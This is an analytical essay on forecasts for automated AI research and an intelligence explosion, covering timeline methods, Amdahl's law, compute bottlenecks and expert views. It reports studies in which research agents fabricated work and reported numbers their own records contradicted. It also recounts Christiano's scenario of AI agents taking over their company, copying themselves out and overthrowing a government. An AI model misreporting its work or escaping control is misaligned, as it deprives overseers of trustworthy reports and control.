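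Each point on the capabilities index now seems to multiply uplift by more than it used to. In the ECI method, Lifland and colleagues extend that increase in a straight line. If the staff's reports are accurate, the forecast for SAR is December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of today's uplift appeared within the past year, so the increase is steeper and the forecast moves up to July.

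In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to come before superintelligence.

The earliest date comes from the filtered model. Lifland and colleagues ran the simulations with the old parameter ranges and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September. These runs are at the extreme edge of what the forecasters had thought plausible, where the model has been checked least.

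A single measurement also gives little information about how quickly the speedup is growing. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the surviving runs. Overall, they expected a SAR in 2027, which is less extreme than the filtered median. They also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

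### How independent the methods are

Six methods mostly agree on 2027, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because they share much of their evidence. The filtered model and the research-taste extrapolation both depend on how fast Anthropic has been improving its models. If the company's earlier benchmark scores understated what its models could do, as METR thought possible, both dates are too early. The staff's reports support the labour-uplift method and one version of the ECI method. The automation levels come from ratings by Claude. Nearly all of this evidence is about one company during one year, and the same few forecasters decided what value of each quantity would count as a SAR.

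Cotra's calculation that compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year (Cotra) adds little independent support, because it starts from the same METR report.

The methods differ in how much they depend on AI being the cause of the speedup. The filtered model requires AI to be responsible for an acceleration of 1.7, so Tadepalli's objection weakens it directly. The research-taste extrapolation requires only that the recent pace continue. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that anyone who accepts the faster pace but doubts AI's role has to attribute it to something else, such as progress having become easier. If the other cause is experiment compute, though, the recent pace is less likely to last.

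The November forecasts therefore rest on about two pieces of evidence, a measured rise in Anthropic's pace and reports by its staff and its models of how much work AI now does. This evidence justifies a large move towards earlier dates. But the similarity of the forecast dates is a poor guide to their accuracy, since Kokotajlo's three methods also agreed with one another in August.

Comparable evidence from another company would be a better test than a seventh extrapolation from Anthropic. The evidence from other companies so far is less dramatic than Anthropic's. According to Tadepalli, Google DeepMind's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

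## Will AI research be fully automated soon or much later?

The November forecasts extend a curve of partial automation until AI can do all the research at a company like Anthropic. People who accept today's figures still disagree about whether the curve goes that far. "Full automation" can also mean either that AI is able to do all the research or that it actually does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. A company might still keep its researchers then, because of regulation or because it is slow to change. The dates below are for when research becomes automatable, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

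### Clark's case for 2028

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, but he based the estimate on public information and said he reached his conclusion reluctantly. He did not expect this in 2026, but he thought that within a year or two a model might train its successor from start to finish, probably at a size well below the frontier, where training is cheaper.

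According to Clark, AI researchers spend most of their time taking a system that works, making some part of it bigger, fixing what breaks and scaling it up again. They also run many variations of old experiments. Only occasionally does someone have an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. He thinks very little of the everyday work requires unusual insight, so an AI that is a good engineer but uncreative could still keep improving AI, though more slowly.

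AI has become a good engineer quickly, at least on tests with checkable answers:

| Test | Task | Best score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Fix reported bugs in real software | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, April 2026 |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in machine-learning contests | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |

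A fourth test, PostTrainBench, is closer to the task of building a successor. An agent gets a small language model and has to improve it through further training. In April 2026 the top agents' models scored 25–28%, while the versions made by the AI companies' own researchers scored 51%.

Clark also points to the money going into automating AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic openly aim to do and for which a startup called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading company, counting AI agents, would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. Spending on this scale makes some progress very likely, but it doesn't show that the last steps to full automation are within reach.

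Clark acknowledged weaknesses in his evidence. Mathematicians gave a Gemini model about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. It produced 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. Clark also counted it slightly against his case that no newer machine insight had replaced Move 37, the famous surprise move that the Go program AlphaGo had made ten years earlier.

That part of the evidence was out of date within months. In October, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) cited AI contributions to solutions of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, and said that AI had often supplied the core insights in such work. The objection that AI lacks originality is now much weaker than it was in May. But mathematicians and computers can check a proof, so the better case for later dates concerns research that nobody can easily check.

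### Work that is hard to grade

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. Code is easy to score because a program can be run and timed, but it may take months to learn whether a research question was worth asking, and experts may still disagree afterwards. AI therefore gets few reliable training signals for the research decisions that people still make. Der Spiegel (2026) concludes that an AI that cannot tell whether its own invention is good may get stuck after one round of self-improvement.

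For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the 1-to-6 scale that conference reviewers use. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

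The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first ideas also resembled the researchers' own. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

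*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because the agent described work it had never done or reported numbers that its own records contradicted. The grading was strict, since one failed item was enough to fail a paper. Even so, a company can hardly hand over its research to agents whose reports it has to check line by line.

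One of several good replies to these results is that agents are improving. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, though GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which may have helped it. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. But when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the failures recurred.

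Another reply is that the AI reviewers, which the agents partly ignored, noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, a company could train judgement much as it trained coding, using the reviewer's verdicts as the training signal. This would remove the main obstacle, but the experiment can't show that it works, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

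The leading companies may need little open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of frontier development depends on it and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If Clark's description of the work is right, agents that can't write a good conference paper could still build a better model.

Anthropic makes the same argument in an essay Clark co-wrote, and adds that taste might be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Explaining why a joke is funny once looked out of reach too. The essay's main evidence is the test in which Claude's preferred next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time. But Anthropic reports in a footnote that when it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. An AI that made every decision would correct some mistakes but also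 overrule many good choices.

The dispute about taste is partly about data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that much of what researchers know has never been written down. For example, people learn over years how to run dozens of research programmes at once. He argues that recording experts at work would take months, that the first attempt would probably fail, and that such delays could add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI training, finds that good ones need scarce human experts and that rushing produces "slop".

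Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought replies that people learn from far less data than AI does. He argues that much more efficient learning must be possible, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that companies have billions to spend on finding out how. Reed answers that inventing a new way to learn is probably the kind of work an automated researcher would be worst at. Davidson's example shows that efficient learning is possible, but it provides little evidence about whether AI will discover it in 2028 or 2040.

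### The last tasks

Even a small amount of work that AI can't do would hold back the rest. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of research, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and does that share *s* times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of work AI takes over | AI does it 10 times as fast | AI does it instantly |
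|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 1,000× |

If 90% of the work becomes instantaneous, research can go at most 10 times faster, and if 99% does, at most 100 times faster. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the maximum speedup by ten, just as the first 90% did. The right-hand column of this table shows Kwa's formula for labour uplift, 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the work that is automated.

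If AI took over half of the remaining human work every year, going from 90% to 99% automation would take 3.3 years. It could take much longer if the last tasks are different in kind. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that a junior developer who can handle projects of a few weeks is not automatically ready to lead one that lasts for years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites similar work by the economist Jones, in which the research steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI adds to the production of ideas.

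Anthropic argues that AI research could speed up enormously even if Claude never develops good research taste. If setting directions is 5% of a researcher's job and Claude does everything else, each researcher can direct up to 20 times as much work. The faster research might then produce an AI that can set directions too.

People may also change how they work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) compares Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law, the observation that people with more computing power tend to attempt bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A researcher with cheap agents could test a hundred ideas instead of picking the best three, and would need less taste to find a good one. This only works while there is enough computing power to run the experiments.

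World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* accepts that unautomated tasks slow economy-wide growth, but calculates that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the drag.

However, the list of human tasks may grow. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which each time AI takes over some of the work, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution from them. There are already small signs of this at Anthropic, where staff now have to review Claude's code and choose among far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue. A count of the old tasks that AI has taken over would miss this new work.

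The last-tasks argument is a good reason to distrust a curve that rises smoothly from 26% automation to 99%. It is a weaker reason to expect a plateau of decades, because a company stuck at 95% would be doing research much faster than any company does today while it worked on the last 5%.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of short timelines. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but to spread slowly, as electricity did. After the scientific discoveries behind electricity, people needed decades to build useful products and reorganise work around them.

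In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) conceded to a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

So the framework is mainly a theory of what happens outside AI companies. It can't show that research inside them will be hard to automate, since Narayanan names self-improvement as the development that could invalidate it. He and Kapoor have to rely on other arguments for that claim. Kapoor drew the diagrams that Toner and colleagues adapted to illustrate Amdahl's law and the expanding pie, and both men helped run the experiment with the two conference papers. The report on that experiment discloses that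 some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

Transformer reports that they also use self-driving cars as a warning. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but driving has taken decades because every round of learning on real roads has to be safe. The comparison fits medicine or manufacturing better than AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. It would fit AI research better if the final tasks turned out to involve managing people, building data centres or learning from how customers use a product.

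More data might not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found at their workshop that each side could explain away the other's evidence. When AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a basic limit, while people who expect full automation soon see poor software that someone will soon fix. When AI automates another block of tasks, the second group expects the rest to follow, while sceptics say these were the tasks that were easy to describe and check. Sceptics would find it harder to dismiss success on a long project with an unclear goal and no automatic score, and Clark would find it just as hard to dismiss repeated failure at such projects by several more generations of models.

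### If computing power grows more slowly

Much of AI's recent progress came from spending on chips, which cannot keep growing this fast for long. Four more years of quadrupling would take Anthropic's compute spending from nearly $40 billion a year to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of US GDP. Chip factories and power grids may reach their limits sooner. Better algorithms might not make up for the slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute.

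*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. It uses OpenAI's own projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Such a slowdown would have little effect on early milestones but would delay later ones much more. As an illustration, suppose the time horizon at 80% success starts at Claude Opus 4.6's one hour in February 2026 and doubles every four months until the start of 2029, then every eight months. It would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030, about nine months later than without the slowdown, and 20,000 hours in the second half of 2032, almost two years later than without it.

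The same reasoning applies to the yearly chance of full automation. Nobody knows how much more effective compute full automation needs. If the amount could lie anywhere in a wide range, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how much of that range companies cover that year. They cover a lot while spending multiplies, and much less once spending can no longer grow that fast. The AI Futures Project cites slower growth in compute and staff as one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

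These invented numbers illustrate the effect. In both columns, the chance that AI research becomes fully automated in a given year, if it hasn't already, is 15% through 2030. In the second column, the chance then drops to 4% a year.

| Full automation arrives | Chance stays at 15% a year | Chance falls to 4% after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 48% | 48% |
| 2031–2040 | 42% | 17% |
| After 2040 or never | 10% | 35% |

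In the second column, most of the probability lies either before 2031 or after 2040. Despite this change, the median moves only from early 2031 to early 2032. It also falls at the start of a decade in which full automation is fairly unlikely, so the median alone would be a poor summary of this forecast.

A drop from 15% to 4% is deliberately steep. Growth would more likely taper over several years, which would blur the two clusters. It may also slow later than OpenAI projected in 2025, because OpenAI's revenue, which pays for chips, has more than doubled in the past year. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure is still following its curve, but a curve that is about to flatten can look the same. Two of the researchers who wrote the economics paper reviewed the possible bottlenecks in a note that METR (2026) published in July. They did not find the evidence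 for any bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

If the yearly chance does fall, forecasts will need large revisions in the early 2030s. If AI research isn't fully automated by 2031, a 15% yearly chance from then on would mean even odds of full automation within a little over four years, while a 4% yearly chance would mean even odds within 17 years.

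## Would automated research set off an intelligence explosion?

If AI takes over AI research, progress will speed up, but we can't infer from the date of automation whether it will keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion need not follow, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or if research runs short of something AI can't supply, progress could jump to a higher speed when AI takes over and then slow down.

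Most work on the subject concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. More chips would speed up progress further, but a company can change its software much faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

### The condition for an explosion

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI software and *R* the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

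growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps and is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as the easy ones run out.

While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does it, *R* depends on *A*, because better software provides more and better AI researchers on the same chips. If *R* grows as A^κ, the equation becomes

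growth rate of A ∝ A^(λκ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves only if r = λκ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β(1 − r)) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last if *r* is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if *r* is 0.8. The eleventh doubling therefore takes a quarter as long as the first if *r* is 1.2, and four times as long if *r* is 0.8.

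Taken literally, an *r* of 1.2 produces infinitely good software in less than eight times the length of the first doubling. Real software must have some limit, so Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, let *r* fall as software approaches it. They start with AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each working at 30 times human speed. They assume that computing power stays constant and that nobody pauses the work for safety. Their other main assumptions are:

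| Quantity | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2–32× | 8× |
| *r* after the initial speedup | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before the limit | 10⁶–10¹⁶× | |

In about 60% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, at least three years of AI progress, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, happens within one year. In about 20%, at least ten years of progress does. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

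Even if *r* is below 1 and there is no explosion, a large initial speedup could still change the world very quickly. Suppose research starts at eight times its old speed, with β = 1 and *r* = 0.8. Software would then double 15 times, improving more than 30,000-fold, before progress slowed to its old speed.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI software is worth as much as doubling the research effort (κ = 1). Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected several published estimates and added one of his own, for the efficiency of running AI models:

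| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 also draws on computer vision, with adjustments. Eth and Davidson had earlier put *r* between 1 and 4 in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025).

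The last two rows come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which warns readers not to trust these estimates much. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research. Counting staff and computing power at one company instead leaves out academic research. If outside research grew more slowly than the companies did, the true *r* is higher than the estimates. The data on software efficiency are also poor, because they give only an average growth rate over many years.

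The model may also be unsuitable for studying an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year, but in an explosion they would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also treats better AI as more researchers. Ho and Whitfill note that unlimited copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little, and that nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much cleverer researcher is worth.

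### The compute bottleneck

AI can multiply research labour on a fixed stock of chips, but not the chips needed for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, which gives labour a weight of one-third in the Cobb–Douglas formula that Cotra uses. If experiment compute stays fixed, κ then falls from 1 to 1/3, and the language-model estimate of *r* falls from 1.89 to 0.63. That estimate would be 0.95 with Cotra's equal weights and 1.04 with Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55. Labour's weight is poorly measured, and a modest disagreement about it is enough to change the answer.

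Smarter AI raises κ again. If doubling software efficiency provided twice as many AI researchers and also made each one twice as useful, labour would quadruple and κ would double. Davidson and Houlden account for both the bottleneck and smarter AI, and their median estimate is still above 1.

In the Cobb–Douglas formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. A more general formula allows for a hard ceiling:

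R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *L* is labour and *C* is experiment compute, both relative to today, and ρ measures how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, effort cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level, however many AI researchers there are.

| Increase in labour | Effort at ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
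|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 1,000× | 2.0× | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| 100,000× | 2.0× | 5.5× | 20× | 316× |
| Unlimited | 2× | 5.7× | 32× | Unlimited |

A value of −0.4 matches one estimate for American manufacturing, and estimates from across the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Economists measured the other values in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Their data also measure the effect of adding workers rather than using smarter ones. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early, so Davidson finds it implausible that the maximum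 speed-up is below tenfold.

He also argues that experiments need less compute as software improves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments it can run close to the size of the largest models, but Davidson thinks algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past decade if those were the bottleneck. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips in that time, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell.

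Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and chips changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. A strong shift towards chips would suggest that the two are good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A value above 1 means that there is no hard ceiling.

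They estimated 2.58 when they measured raw computing power and −0.10 when they counted near-frontier experiments instead. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other at all. The two results lie at opposite ends of the debate, yet both come from the same 27 observations and rely on the assumption that research always used a third as much computing power as training. The study shows how much the estimate depends on what counts as an experiment, but it can't establish which estimate is right.

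Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10–40% after allowing for the bottleneck. He defines an explosion as effective compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, which is a stricter test than three years of progress in one year.

### What METR's report changes

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's report on Anthropic says about each:

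1. More capable AI provides more research labour, counting quality as well as quantity.
2. More labour produces more total research effort.
3. More effort produces more capable AI.

In the basic model, the first two stages together determine κ and the third determines λ/β.

The biggest change is to the first stage, which Davidson now considers much stronger than he used to. During the period METR studied, Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of capability, and that apparently added much more research labour than he would have expected.

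Davidson has changed his view of the second stage only slightly. If compute were an extreme bottleneck, faster growth in labour alone would hardly have changed the pace of research. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace doubled is evidence against this. By Cotra's arithmetic, software progress must have become two to three times as fast, which is at or above the ceiling for ρ = −1. This argument weakens if Anthropic also expanded its experiment compute faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects. A ceiling at ten or thirty times today's pace would not have shown up yet, and Davidson always considered these later bottlenecks more plausible.

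He considers the third stage a bit stronger too, because METR thought that factors other than AI had contributed to the speedup in late 2025, so the same effort apparently produced more progress. This is the least convincing of the three updates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without strengthening the feedback. The paper defines a "recursive reproduction number", which compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. Small improvements compound when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below. If reinforcement learning only gave researchers a fresh supply of easy improvements, progress would speed up for a while even if this number stayed the same.

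The doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that *r* exceeds 1 either. AI has been taking over more of the work, and that alone makes research faster. This source of acceleration ends once AI does all of it, after which the pace could rise or fall.

Davidson concludes that an explosion has become moderately more likely, though the evidence "doesn't feel overwhelming at all". He is less confident than the AI Futures Project that one will happen. In an earlier version of his post, he expected full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he thought society couldn't cope with that pace.

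### How many researchers can work at once?

A factory with twice the workers and machines can always produce twice as many goods, but twice as many researchers may not make twice as much progress, because making the same discovery twice is no better than making it once. The basic model allows for some duplication through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't produce infinite progress in five minutes, since they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

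Trammell (2026) therefore adds a quantity called "parallelization technology" in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. It covers whatever helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once.

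If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the basic model holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely, even if *r* is above 1.

A new copy of an automated researcher starts with everything the others know and can read their code and experiment logs without the months of training a person would need. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

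Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. METR ran a related test on NanoGPT, a small language-model training program that people compete to speed up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The result fits the idea that adding AI labour soon uses up the easy improvements, though the agents' results came from a single run and better models may keep making progress for longer.

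The time it takes to build a new model may also limit an explosion. An improvement can help with later research only once researchers can use a system that includes it. In Burtsev's model, if small gains grow by a factor of 1.2 with each development cycle, they need almost four cycles to double, no matter how much research happens within each cycle. That takes about 11 months if a cycle lasts three months, and under four months if it lasts one. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training runs and experiments, which would allow shorter cycles.

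### Algorithms that need more compute

Part of past software progress depended on growing compute, but estimates of *r* treat all of it as if it would have happened anyway. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), the transformer's gain over the older LSTM design rose from about 6-fold in small training runs of 10^15 operations to 28-fold at 10^17. At the scale researchers were using in 2017, when the transformer appeared, the estimated gain was 91-fold.

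Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that, as compute grew between 2017 and 2025, the efficiency of the first, largest phase of training improved about 21,400-fold, doubling roughly every seven months. If training runs had been held at 10^18 operations, the improvement would have been only 155-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months. Most of that slower progress came from the switch to the transformer.

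If software progress on fixed compute is about half as fast as the estimates assumed, *r* is about half as large. The language-model figure of 1.89 would fall to about 0.95, before accounting for the shortage of experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until training compute catches up.

This pattern may not hold in an intelligence explosion. Companies looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academics already do. Forethought adds that today's much larger training runs may have made many algorithms worth finding that earlier researchers had no way to test. If so, past progress is a poor guide to how much remains to be found. It is also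 unclear whether reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress, depends on scale to the same degree.

### Two economic models

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how strong the feedback is now. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so efficiency grows in proportion to effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must raise effort by about 15%.

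Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. If AI made no difference to research at the start and a fourfold difference at the end, as a staff survey suggested, each point added about 9%. The loop was therefore getting stronger but could not yet sustain itself. The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October changes this little because it covers only labour. If labour has half the weight in research, total effort rises about 3.5-fold, or 8% per point over the same 16 points, and less per point if the newer models score higher. However, these averages could hide a much stronger effect in recent months, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing.

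They also expect temporary "growth spurts". AI may quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to measure and then have little left to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Tadepalli's model drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. If only capability improves, more and more tasks have to share the same chips.

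He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, with a central estimate of 3.45 for returns, which only need to exceed 1. Efficiency is less certain, at the 1.07 shown earlier. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, but he says the inputs are too poor to treat this share as a probability. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure, since an explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

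The model leaves out experiment compute, so it may make an explosion look easier than it is. It also leaves out AI with better research taste than any human, which could make an explosion more likely. It assumes people always do some share of the tasks, so it doesn't cover fully automated research. Like the other estimates, it puts the world close enough to the threshold for an explosion that a reasonable change in assumptions changes the answer from yes to no.

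### From AI research to everything else

An explosion in AI research would not necessarily produce AI that is superhuman at everything right away. AI 2027 originally forecast that the last step, from an AI vastly better than people at AI research to one superintelligent in every field, would take only about five months. The same team's newer model also treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as another milestone of AI research.

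Tadepalli thinks many people with long timelines doubt that an AI could become skilled in other fields by improving its own code. They believe those skills depend on data from the fields themselves, which better code can't produce. METR's report doesn't give them a reason to change their minds, because it studied how fast Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks. Tadepalli finds this data bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

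Cunningham and colleagues' model also allows for the possibility that AI gets better at programming and mathematics at an accelerating rate while improving slowly in messier fields. They distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones feed back into research.

But they also describe how narrow progress could spread. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while it works. Mastering a new field would then take much less data. This is a good answer to the claim that narrow AI research can't lead to broad ability, because learning from few examples is partly a technical problem with measurable results. For example, a company can test whether a model learns an unfamiliar programming language from a hundred examples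 instead of a million.

It is a weaker answer to the claim that the last step will take time. Learning to manage a company or judge a legal strategy is much harder to test, and the first SARs may learn no more efficiently than today's models until they invent a better method. If they invent one early, TED-AI could follow within months, but otherwise the gap could last for years even while AI research accelerates.

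## How far apart are the forecasts of experts, and why?

Forecasts for AI that can do nearly everything people can range from 2027 to the middle of the century. METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and within 17 days at least five well-known writers and researchers had revised or restated their views. Most surveys and crowd forecasts were made before that report.

### Individual forecasts

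Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland wrote the timelines forecast behind AI 2027. Jurkovic now puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 (*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, 2026).

Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, described a scenario in which a swarm of AI agents takes control of the company that runs it, copies itself onto outside computers and eventually overthrows the US government. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports that Christiano finds this plausible within 6 to 12 months unless people act quickly, though he stresses that timelines are highly uncertain. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

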